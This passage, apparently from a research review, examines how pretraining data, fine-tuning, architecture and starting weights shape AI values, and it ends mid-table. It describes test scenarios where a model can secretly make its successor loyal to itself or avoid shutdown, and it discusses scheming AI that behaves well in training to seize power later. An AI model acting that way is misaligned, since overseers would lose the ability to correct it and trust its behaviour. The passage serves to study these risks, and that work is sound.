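- For a third version, they added synthetic documents in which AI systems misbehave, amounting to about 1% of the data.
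- For a fourth, they added the same amount of synthetic text in which AI systems face similar temptations and behave well.

The synthetic documents took many forms, including news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction. On average, each scenario appeared in nearly 3,000 documents of each kind.

To measure the effect, the researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with two actions to choose between. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the goals the developers specified or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The misaligned option always offers something useful for many goals, such as more resources or a way to avoid shutdown. Each question appeared in eight formats, with the answers in both orders. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions, which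 came from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and the researchers deliberately wrote no documents about them.

| Version | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect. Their effect also appeared on the textbook questions, so the model can't simply have remembered what the AI did in each scenario. The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. The increase from 45% to 51% didn't carry over to the textbook questions, and a model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. A score near 50% could mean a model has no consistent tendency, or that it has strong tendencies in opposite directions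 on different questions.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four versions the same post-training. They fine-tuned each one on 2.15 million conversations, including about 150,000 on safety, and then trained it on 270,000 pairs of answers to favour the better answer in each pair. Afterwards they tested the models with a system prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The unfiltered version chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version with good examples. The gap had been 36 points before post-training, so most of it remained.

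The version with bad examples ended up better than the unfiltered one, though still worse than the one with good examples. The researchers suggest that training on a lot of bad behaviour early on may make it easier for post-training to remove. If so, the data matter, but a developer couldn't predict a model's final behaviour by counting good and bad examples.

The timing of the good examples made only a small difference. After post-training, a model that had received them throughout base training chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model that had received them only in the last 1% of base training. The examples lowered average performance on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points, and they did not protect the models against emergent misalignment from later fine-tuning.

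All four versions had the same architecture and the same basic objective, yet two of them scored 36 points apart. A designer who thinks architecture and objective determine an AI's values would have to explain this difference, most easily by denying that the test measures values. The models answered multiple-choice questions and took no real actions, and a base model told that it is an AI assistant may only be predicting what such an assistant would do. Tice and his co-authors call their tests simplistic and say that models of this size can't manage more realistic ones. They also didn't have the resources to repeat the training with different random starting weights, so a 6-point difference could be due to chance, though a 36-point difference is unlikely to be.

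### The same fine-tuning data in different models

Emergent misalignment provides a second kind of test. In the original experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning the language model GPT-4o on insecure computer code made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Other researchers have since reproduced the effect in many models and with other narrow data, such as bad medical advice.

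Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets with the same settings, which gave them 104 fine-tuned models. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out any test item that belonged to the subject of the fine-tuning data. Their score measures how much of the possible worsening took place:

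shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and 60% after, the shift is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5.

For 12 of the 13 datasets, control models trained on the same questions with good answers hardly changed, so the shift came from the content of the bad answers and not from fine-tuning itself. The size of the shift also depended on the dataset. On average across the models, fine-tuning on flattering answers caused a shift of 0.33, more than twice the shift from incorrect financial advice.

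Here are the average shifts for the eight models:

| Model | Average shift |
| --- | --- |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

The same data had a large effect on some models and almost none on others, so something other than the fine-tuning data also matters. The tiny shift in Qwen3.8-27B may come from how the model was fine-tuned, rather than from its architecture alone. In 48 of its 64 layers, this model replaces the usual attention mechanism with a state-space mechanism, which carries a running summary along the text. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights alone and trains small additions to some of them. The additions reached the attention mechanism in the other 16 layers but not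 the state-space mechanism. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation for the tiny shift.

If they are right, the architecture protected Qwen3.8-27B by limiting what this training method could change, and a different method might have changed it as much as the other models. But Qwen3.8-27B also differs from those models in its training data and post-training, and the experiment can't separate these influences. Ministral-3-14B had the highest score, but some of that score may not reflect values. The model lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ability, and a less capable model gives more wrong answers without favouring any outcome.

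*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently. Both had more than 200 billion weights, and larger models were generally more affected. Domingues and his co-authors found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion weights, so they couldn't have seen an effect that begins at 200 billion. The models in the 12-model comparison also learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, and in most cases stopping training early avoided misalignment while keeping over 90% of the performance on the task. The same data can therefore produce different results depending on how long a model is trained.

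*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) examines the model's state before fine-tuning to look for the source of the variation. The researchers recorded the internal activity that each test question produced in the model before it was trained on the narrow data. From this activity, they could partly predict how well aligned the model's answers to that question would be after fine-tuning. The earlier state consists mostly of content learned in pretraining.

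### Different values from the same preferences

Other researchers have examined what remains of a base model's values when developers give two models the same further training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied reward models, which score responses in reinforcement learning from human feedback and are usually built from an existing language model.

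Researchers asked reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in their vocabularies as an answer. Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preferences, but the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest to "Freedom". The researchers then put 54 versions of the question to ten leading reward models. In the 27 positive versions, the models built on Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma to words about relationships. In the 27 negative versions, which asked for things like the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models differed in the same way.

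They then trained their own pairs of reward models, one from a small Llama model and one from a small Gemma model, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two narrowed for roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In separate runs with another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 preferences to reduce the gap substantially, and that amount didn't close the gap between either model and a third one, Qwen. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed markedly after more than 630,000 preferences, although that team used a method that preserves more of the original model.

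This is good evidence that a model's state before post-training affects the preferences it ends up with. A ranking of single words is a limited measure of values, but a reward model's scores guide the training of other models, so its preferences can spread to them. The title attributes the difference to pretraining, which is the most likely source because it involves far more data than any other stage. But Llama and Gemma also differ in architecture, vocabulary and starting weights, and Christian and colleagues did not vary these separately from pretraining.

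A model's values depend on the training objective as well as the data. Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained models on the same synthetic preferences with different preference-optimisation algorithms, which turn preferences into weight changes in different ways. The resulting models expressed different values.

### Crossing architecture with data

An experiment that varies the data and keeps the architecture fixed can show that data matter. It can't show that architecture doesn't, for the same reason that a thousand copies of one design can't reveal what the design contributes. To compare the two, researchers would have to train at least two architectures from scratch on each of at least two datasets. Suppose they did, and measured how often each model chose a harmful action:

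| | Dataset P | Dataset Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture 1 | 10% | 40% |
| Architecture 2 | 20% | 70% |

These invented numbers allow three comparisons:

average effect of data = (40 + 70) ÷ 2 − (10 + 20) ÷ 2 = 40 points

average effect of architecture = (20 + 70) ÷ 2 − (10 + 40) ÷ 2 = 20 points

interaction = (70 − 20) − (40 − 10) = 20 points

The interaction measures how much more the data matter in one architecture than in the other. Researchers who had trained only architecture 1 would have found a 30-point effect of data and learned nothing about the other two quantities.

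A fair version of this experiment would use the same objective and vocabulary for every model, and several random sets of starting weights for each combination of architecture and dataset. The models would also have to be about equally competent, since otherwise a weaker architecture could look like a less kind one. The result would still depend on which architectures and datasets the researchers chose. Either factor would look unimportant if they barely varied it, for example by comparing two nearly identical transformers or two nearly identical collections of web text. There is therefore no general answer to how much of an AI's values comes from architecture and how much from data, just as the heritability of a trait depends on how much people's genes and surroundings vary.

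Two of the experiments described above already have a crossed layout. Domingues and colleagues combined eight models with 13 datasets, and Christian and colleagues combined different base models with different sets of preferences. Both used models that companies had already trained on their own data, so a difference between models could come from the architecture or from anything the models had already learned. Domingues and colleagues list this among their study's limitations.

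The amount of computing required is a serious obstacle to training models from scratch. Each training run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on an NVIDIA H100, a chip that companies use to train large models. Adding a second architecture, and training both on all four versions of the data with three sets of starting weights for each combination, would require 24 runs and about 480,000 chip-hours. Researchers can test every combination in much smaller networks, but the goals they can study there are simpler, such as reaching a piece of cheese in a maze.

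## What an architecture favours when the data leave the goal open

Researchers can test the design view directly in small networks by checking what the networks do before training. In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, Gaier and Ha (2019) looked for wiring that suits a task so well that the values of the weights hardly matter.

### Behaviour from wiring alone

One of their tasks uses a cart on a short track with a pole hanging from it. The cart has to swing the pole upright and balance it without leaving the track. Call the centre of the track 0, with negative positions to the left and positive ones to the right. In a simplified version of some wiring that Gaier and Ha found, the cart's position passes through a connection with weight *w*, then a neuron that flips the sign, then a second connection with the same weight:

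force = −w × w × position = −w² × position

At position 2, a weight of 0.5 gives a force of −0.5, and a weight of −2 gives a force of −8. The strength varies, but the force always points back towards the centre. If the two connections had separate weights of 0.5 and −2, the force would be +2, and the cart would run off the end of the track.

Gaier and Ha found their wiring with an evolutionary search:

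1. Start with a population of tiny networks that have only a few connections between inputs and outputs.
2. Give every connection in a network the same weight, run the network on the task and record its score. Do this for six weights between −2 and 2.
3. Rank the networks, usually by average score and by how few connections they have.
4. Copy the best ones with random changes, such as a new neuron, a new connection or a different activation function (the fixed function a neuron applies to its sum). Then go back to step 2.

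They compared the winners with ordinary hand-designed networks on three tasks: the cart, a two-legged walker on rough ground, and a racing car. Higher scores are better.

| Task and network | Separate random weights | One random shared weight | Best shared weight | Trained weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pole, searched wiring | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
| Pole, ordinary wiring | 21 | 7 | 8 | 918 |
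| Walker, searched wiring | −46 | 51 | 261 | 332 |
| Walker, ordinary wiring | −129 | −107 | −35 | 347 |
| Car, searched wiring | −69 | 375 | 608 | 893 |
| Car, ordinary wiring | −82 | −85 | −37 | 906 |

When every connection shared one well-chosen weight, the networks found by the search balanced the pole, walked inefficiently and drove wildly but competently. They did badly when each connection had its own random weight, so their behaviour still depended on a pattern in the weights.

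The method also worked on images of handwritten digits, though less impressively. The network it found got 82% right on average with a random shared weight and 91.9% with the best one, about the same as a linear classifier with thousands of trained weights (91.6%). A small image network with trained weights got 99.3%.

### The search learned the task

The weights of these networks were untrained, but the wiring wasn't. For the pole task, the search ran a population of 192 networks for 1,024 generations, so it made nearly 200,000 evaluations of networks by their scores on the task. Information that normally goes into the weights went into the structure:

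architecture = Search(objective, data)

Other researchers have put the information in the choice of connections or inside the neurons. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, gave each connection in a large random network a score. They used only the connections with the highest scores and adjusted the scores to reduce the loss on labelled images. They never changed the weights, but the connections they kept formed a network that recognised images as well as a somewhat larger trained one. Choosing which 500 of 1,000 connections to keep can store about 995 bits, almost one per connection. Pedersen and Risi (2023), in *Learning to Act through Evolution of Neural Diversity in Random Neural Networks*, also kept the weights random, but evolved six numbers inside each neuron. On similar control tasks, their networks performed about as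 well as networks with evolved weights.

So an architecture can encode a behaviour, but the information about which behaviour to encode has to come from somewhere. A designer searching for architectures that produce gentle behaviour would need a way to measure gentleness, and anyone with a good measure could use it to train the weights instead.

### Why random networks produce simple functions

Developers of large AI systems usually choose a general-purpose architecture, whose inductive bias is less specific than that of wiring selected to solve one task. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) studied this bias by filling networks with random weights and looking at the functions they computed.

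They fed each network a grid of points and treated its outputs as the pixels of a picture. Simple functions produce pictures with a few smooth regions, while complex functions produce pictures that look like static. They measured complexity in three ways, including how well the outputs compressed, and the measures largely agreed.

Networks with random weights and the common activation function ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0, produced simple functions virtually every time. Simple functions would almost never appear if random weights made every function equally likely. For example, if a network answers yes or no at each of 100 points on a grid, there are 2^100 possible patterns of answers, and nearly all of them look like static. ReLU networks can represent complex functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights that random draws are very unlikely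 to produce.

Teney and colleagues traced this preference to particular components:

| Pushes towards simple functions | Makes no difference | Pushes towards complex functions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU and similar activation functions | More neurons in each layer | Other activation functions, such as sine |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's internal numbers | | More layers |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | | Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does |
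| Small weights | | Large weights |

More layers and larger weights make a sine network much more complex but have little effect in a ReLU network. A network built to have no preference between slowly and rapidly varying functions produced random outputs that looked like static. It was practically useless for learning, so an architecture with no bias at all is not a safe, neutral choice.

The same components matter in transformers. Teney and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model, random weights and had it generate sequences of 100 tokens. The sequences were fairly repetitive, and how repetitive they were depended on the activation function.

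One of their experiments resembles a choice between goals. They trained small networks on pictures of handwritten digits next to a coloured band, where both the digit and the strength of the colour predicted the right answer. Then they made one of the two clues random to see which one each network relied on. Networks that favoured simple functions relied on the colour. Networks that favoured moderately complex functions were better at using the digit, but those with a still stronger preference for complexity were worse at it. The training data were the same each time, and only the activation function and a fixed multiplier in front of it changed.

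A follow-up by Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched for better activation functions for particular tasks. For images, the best ones were nearly identical to ReLU and its close relatives. For tables of data and some other problems, functions that favoured more complexity worked better. These studies don't rule out that the training algorithm adds biases of its own.

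### A worked example with Bayes' rule

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and pits. Suppose the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level. "Go right" and "get the coin" then fit the data equally well. Suppose too that the architecture favours "go right" by 9 to 1, perhaps because recognising a coin takes more machinery than moving in one direction. Bayes' rule gives the odds after new data:

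new odds = old odds × P(data | "go right") ÷ P(data | "get the coin")

Successful play on an ordinary level is equally likely under both goals, so it leaves the odds between them unchanged. If the coin were somewhere else and successful play were 20 times as likely under "get the coin", that level would multiply the odds in favour of that goal by 20.

| Training levels | Odds of "go right" to "get the coin" | Probability of "go right" |
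| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 100,000 with the coin at the right | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| The same, plus one with the coin elsewhere | 9 to 20 | 31% |
| The same, plus two with the coin elsewhere | 9 to 400 | 2% |

The architecture's bias decides which goal the system learns as long as the data leave the goal open, but a small amount of data that distinguishes between the goals can overcome even a strong bias. If the architecture had favoured "go right" by 99 to 1, three such levels would have cut the probability of that goal to about 1%.

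Real training only approximates this rule. It makes small changes to weights rather than comparing two complete hypotheses, so a network may end up with a mixture of both goals. Nobody can determine a figure like 9 to 1 by inspecting an architecture.

### What happened in CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the experiment with 100,000 training levels. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Their other examples include the cheese-seeking network that went to the top right corner of its maze.

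Some agents get the moved coin by accident because it lies in their way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) therefore compared a trained agent in *CoinRun* with a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right. Over 50,000 levels with the coin in random places, the trained agent reached the coin 59.13% of the time and the crude program 55.50%. This small advantage could easily come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and pits.

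Changing the data helped a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent was much more likely to pursue the coin when just 2% of training levels placed it randomly. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere. The maze required more varied data, because the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

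Two per cent of 100,000 levels is 2,000, far more than the two levels in the Bayes example. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare levels can have so little effect. Standard training raises the average score and stops when it is close to the best possible. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and only 0.5% of levels distinguish the two goals. An agent that always moves right can lose at most 0.005 on average, so a training run that stops within 0.01 of the best score may leave the agent unchanged.

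One proposal is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If an agent ignores the coin, those are the levels where the coin isn't in its usual place, so it will see many more of them. An agent that solves this training problem well enough provably can't misgeneralize within the range of levels available. The proof assumes that the reward is correct in unusual levels and that designers can generate them. In experiments, existing versions of the method were more robust than standard training but still failed sometimes.

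All of these remedies change the data and leave the architecture alone. But Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of one agent learned different things, even though they shared most of their network and trained on the same levels. The critic, which predicts rewards, gave high values to positions next to the wall at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was there. The policy, which chooses actions, had learned to go right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the policy continued through it all 114 times the agent reached it.

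### Colour or shape?

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a bias towards colour over shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and found another explanation. The network receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and the green. An agent that learned to find the yellow line through its green channel may prefer a green line to a yellow gem. It is mostly still following one colour channel, even though it seems to care about shape. The channel an agent used could change with the random seed, which set both its starting weights and its training levels.

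Designers choose the format of the input, and that choice can affect a network's goals even if nobody intends it to. The result also shows why experiments like these need careful interpretation, because "colour" and "shape" are the experimenters' categories, and the network may be using something else.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference, with shape generally mattering more than colour. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as red crosses, then let each agent choose between objects in 276 new pairings. The choices were also fairly consistent. For each agent, a single score per object predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in about 90% of pairs.

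They then modelled how training on one object gives value to others:

value of new object = value of training goal × (similarity of new object to goal ÷ similarity of goal to itself)

Suppose a shared shape adds 3 to similarity, a shared colour adds 1, and an agent has learned to value red crosses at 4. A blue cross then has a value of 4 × 3/4 = 3, and a red ring has a value of 4 × 1/4 = 1. When an agent reaches one of the two, the model predicts that it will be the blue cross about 88% of the time. The similarity weights describe the bias, and the researchers estimated them from the agents' behaviour. The full model also lets training on one feature affect the value of another, and it predicted the preferences of agents whose kinds of training had not been used to fit it.

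Brown and Young used only one architecture, so their experiment measures that architecture's bias but does not show what another would favour. They also found that goals from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal.

### Comparing architectures on the same ambiguous data

To find out how structure affects the choice, researchers have to keep the data ambiguous and change the network. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) did this with grammar in *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?* They trained networks to turn statements into questions, a task for which a network could learn either of two rules. If it learned to move the main clause's verb, it would turn "The dog that has barked can swim" into "Can the dog that has barked swim?" If it learned to move the first suitable verb, it would produce "Has the dog that barked can swim?" Every question in the training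 data fitted both rules.

All the architectural features tested affected how the networks generalised, including some with no obvious connection to grammar. But only tree-shaped networks, which combine words into phrases and phrases into sentences instead of processing a sentence word by word, consistently favoured the grammatical kind of rule across two tasks. Building the tree required a correct grammatical analysis of each sentence, so here too someone had to put relevant information into the structure.

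Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* that ordinary transformers can also learn the grammatical rule if training continues long after they have mastered the training examples. Stopping the training earlier would have led to a different conclusion about the architecture's bias.

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) compared the effects of architecture and data more directly, using image recognition. They made pictures with conflicting clues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When a standard image network chose either the shape or the texture, it chose the shape only about 22% of the time. After they trained the same architecture on images with repainted textures, which made texture a poor guide, the figure rose to about 81%.

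Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, varied the architecture, the objective and the alterations to the training images. The choice of architecture had a small but real effect on the networks' preference for texture. Simple alterations such as blurring the images and distorting their colours had a much larger effect. These results are limited to the architectures and alterations they tested, but they are evidence against the idea that a network's structure makes a preference for texture inevitable.

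Evidence about goals in current language models is weaker. The comparison of eight fine-tuned models, for example, couldn't separate architecture from earlier training.

### Does simplicity favour the intended goal?

If training favours simple functions, it might also favour simple goals. People disagree about whether that should be reassuring. The dispute is mostly about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training because it expects this to help it gain power later.

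The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) examined the arguments in *Scheming AIs*. One of them goes roughly like this:

1. A great many long-term goals would give a capable system a reason to behave well in training, because good behaviour would keep its goal intact until it could act on it.
2. Far fewer goals are the ones its designers intended.
3. So, unless training favours the intended goals for some other reason, it seems likely to produce a schemer.

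A related argument is based on simplicity. If almost any long-term goal leads to good performance in training, training can produce a very simple one, whereas the intended goal may be complicated. Carlsmith did not find this decisive, because he thought the difference in simplicity might well be small and a schemer would have to do extra reasoning about how to behave. Still, he put the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers used standard methods to train goal-directed systems capable of it.

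Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same kind of counting would predict that neural networks can't generalise at all. Suppose a network has learned its training examples perfectly and faces ten new yes-or-no questions. There are 1,024 possible sets of answers, and only one is entirely correct. If each set is equally likely, the network has about a 0.1% chance of getting all ten right, yet trained networks often generalise well. Belrose and Pope also rejected the idea that a goal is a separate item that training puts into a slot in the network. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

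The number of possible goals doesn't establish much, because it leaves out how often training produces each one. The random networks in *Neural Redshift* illustrate the problem, since simple functions make up a tiny share of all functions, but nearly all of the random ReLU networks compute simple ones.

But the failure of the counting argument isn't evidence that simplicity favours the intended goal. In CoinRun it seems to have favoured the wrong one, and in the test with coloured bands it favoured the clue the researchers wanted the network to ignore. Simplicity also depends on what a network has already learned. "Get the coin" may be a complicated goal for a network that has never represented a coin. For a language model that already has concepts of honesty and power, a goal that uses either one might add very little complexity.

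In the Bayes example, a level with the coin elsewhere can expose an agent that always moves right, because it behaves differently there from an agent with the intended goal. A perfect schemer would recognise the level as a test and get the coin, just as a system with the intended goal would, so each new level would leave the odds between the two unchanged. More training of this kind could not remove the schemer, and which of the two systems resulted would depend on the initial bias.

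Real schemers might make mistakes, and researchers might find evidence inside the network that its behaviour doesn't reveal. Training might also give a system good values before it becomes capable of scheming. Neither Carlsmith's 25% nor Belrose and Pope's 0.1% is based on measuring how often training produces schemers. The experiments on simplicity can't provide that measurement, because they study functions on grids, clues in images and routes through mazes, and it's unclear how to apply their measures to the goals of a system that understands its own training.

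### Using a bias on purpose

A designer can choose components that change what a network tends to learn, but the known controls are crude. A different activation function may make a network less likely to rely on the easiest clue, but it doesn't determine which harder clue the network uses instead. Too weak a bias toward simplicity also makes the network worse at learning in general.

To choose the right setting, a designer needs a test that separates the intended goal from other goals that fit the training data. Teney and colleagues could tell which networks relied on the digit because they had test images in which the colour was random. A designer who has examples like that can often add some to the training data instead, and changes to the data had large effects in the CoinRun and image experiments. A helpful bias would be most useful where such examples are rare or where the system can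 recognise them, but it's also hardest to check that the bias works in those cases.

Designers may have more success if they make the intended clue easy to use. Suppose the household robot gets a separate signal whenever its gripper touches skin. "Press lightly when the signal is on" is then a simple function of its inputs, and the robot is more likely to learn it than a rule that requires recognising people in camera images. This makes gentleness more likely without hard-wiring a penalty. But the robot may still squeeze a hand in a woollen glove, unless its training includes people wearing gloves.

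## How much of the starting weights survives training

A designer chooses a network's structure, the format of its inputs, and the values its weights have before training. Developers usually draw these starting values at random, so they vary with the random seed. Developers also choose the scale of the draw, which is how widely the values spread around 0. A larger scale adds no information about the world. The starting weights contain such information only if someone prepares them, for example by pretraining a model before post-training.

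A value that a designer puts into the starting weights can last only if training leaves enough of those weights in place. Researchers have mostly measured how much survives by comparing starting weights that differ in ways much simpler than a value, such as in their scale.

### The scale of the random numbers

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained networks to sort small photographs into ten classes. They used 25 starting scales, the largest 25 times the smallest, with ten random seeds for each. To measure what they call initialization memory, they compared accuracy on photographs that the networks had not seen in training:

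initialization memory = average accuracy at the best scale − average accuracy at the worst scale

With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Yet the networks had learned over 99.5% of their training photographs at every scale. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed the gap.

Much less of the starting weights survived other training methods. Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight, reduced the gap to 4.3 points. The gap also depended on the learning rate, the batch size (the number of photographs used for each step) and whether the loss included a penalty on large weights.

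| Training method | Gap with batches of 16 | Gap with batches of 128 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 points | 26.5 points |
| Plain, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| Plain, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| Plain, learning rate 0.01, with a penalty on large weights | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

Das and colleagues also tried a well-tuned standard recipe: a high learning rate, momentum (each step partly continues the previous ones), a mild pull on the weights towards 0, and altered copies of the photographs. The gap fell to zero, and accuracy rose to 94.2%, the highest in the study.

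### Why regularization erases the start

Regularization is any pressure during training that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A penalty on large weights is one example. Das and colleagues explain its effect on the start with a network that has only two weights, *a* and *b*, and multiplies its input by both. Suppose the input is 1 and the correct output is 4:

loss = (ab − 4)²

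slope for a = 2(ab − 4) × b

slope for b = 2(ab − 4) × a

Any two weights whose product is 4 fit perfectly. If training takes very small steps, a² and b² always change by the same amount, so the difference D = a² − b² stays constant. A network that starts at a = 1 and b = 1 has D = 0 and ends at a = 2 and b = 2. One that starts at a = 8 and b = 7 has D = 15 and ends at a = 4 and b = 1. More training can't make their weights match, because both networks already have a loss of 0.

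A penalty on large weights pulls both weights towards 0 even when the network fits the data, and this makes D shrink:

D at the end = D at the start × e^(−2T)

T = strength of the penalty × sum of the learning rates of all steps

When T is 0.94, for example, about 15% of D remains, and when T is 4.7, less than 0.01% remains. The image networks followed a similar pattern. The gap between starting scales was still 17.4 points when T was about 0.94, but under 1 point when T was about 4.7.

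Training without a penalty can also erase the influence of the starting weights, because each training step has a finite size. In plain gradient descent this effect grows with the square of the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001 the square is a millionth, which is why thousands of extra passes didn't help erase that influence. Adam erases it faster because it adjusts the step for each weight separately, so a² and b² no longer change by equal amounts. Das and colleagues use these formulas to organise their results and don't claim to have proved them for large networks.

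They infer that the preference for simple solutions that matters in practice comes from regularization during training rather than from the random starting weights. They also expect that designing the starting weights would do little to improve a network's final performance, though a good choice still helps the network train at all.

These experiments measured the accuracy of image classifiers, not values. A gap of zero doesn't mean that training has removed every effect of the starting weights, because two networks with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, and scale is only one property of those weights.

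### Language models from different seeds

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of language models directly. They used models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with five seeds for each size. For every piece of text, they calculated how far apart two models' predictions were:

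divergence = sum over tokens of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is the probability one model gives a token, and q is the probability the other gives it. If one model gives "blue" 90% and "grey" 10%, while the other gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.37. If the two models agree exactly, the divergence is 0.

At first the models gave every token about the same probability, so their predictions were similar. Between about steps 16 and 256 they learned how common each token is, and became more alike. They then began to use context, and became less alike until about step 2,000, even though they were all getting better at predicting text. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again. The smallest ones hardly did, and finished about as far apart as they had been before they learned anything.

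One likely reason for the difference is that a perfect model of the training text would have only one correct probability for each token. Models that approach those probabilities must also approach each other, and a larger model can get closer. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn stable predictions. They noticed that the models began to reconverge at about the time they formed induction heads, circuits that help a model use patterns from earlier in a text. They did not test either explanation, and their largest model was very small by current standards.

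The agreement was also uneven. Models from different seeds gave similar probabilities to common words and to function words such as "the", but differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they were further apart after training than before it. Answers to most questions about values depend on nouns, verbs and adjectives, so models could differ on values even when their average divergence is low.

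The study can't show how much of this comes from the starting weights, because the seed in these models appears to set the order of the training text as well. To separate the two effects, researchers need models that share either the starting weights or the text order, but not both.

### Passing a preference from one model to another

Researchers can look for traces of shared starting weights in language models through an effect called subliminal learning. Suppose developers make a "teacher" model fond of owls, have it write lists of numbers, and delete everything that isn't a number. A "student" model trained on those lists may begin to name the owl as its favourite animal.

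In the original experiments, the effect appeared when the teacher and student came from the same model, but not when they came from models with different starting weights. The original paper also gave a mathematical argument that applies under certain conditions. If two models start from the same weights, a training step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's also moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about. A shared start therefore seemed necessary. But the language models in these experiments started from an entire pretrained model, so it remained unclear whether the random numbers that pretraining began with mattered on their own.

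Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, suggested why a student would need to share its teacher's starting weights. The teacher's preference might change the numbers it writes through accidental connections in its weights, which only a very similar model would share. Alternatively, the numbers might carry meaningful associations. A cat-loving model might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives, and a student could learn from that whatever its starting weights. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the effect relied on meaningful associations, the noise should have weakened it, but it became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. This is good evidence for accidental connections, but every teacher in the experiment had the same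 starting weights as its student, so it doesn't establish that sharing them is necessary.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested that directly with Pythia, a family of small open language models. Some published versions of Pythia were supposed to differ only in their starting weights. Tang and colleagues checked the saved files and found that after the first training step, these versions all had the same weights as the original model. To make the comparison, they had to train new models from different starting weights.

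They then measured how far a student's probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal exceeded that of a control student trained on numbers from a model with no added preference. They repeated this with many training settings and counted the runs in which the student's probability was higher than every control's.

| What teacher and student share | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
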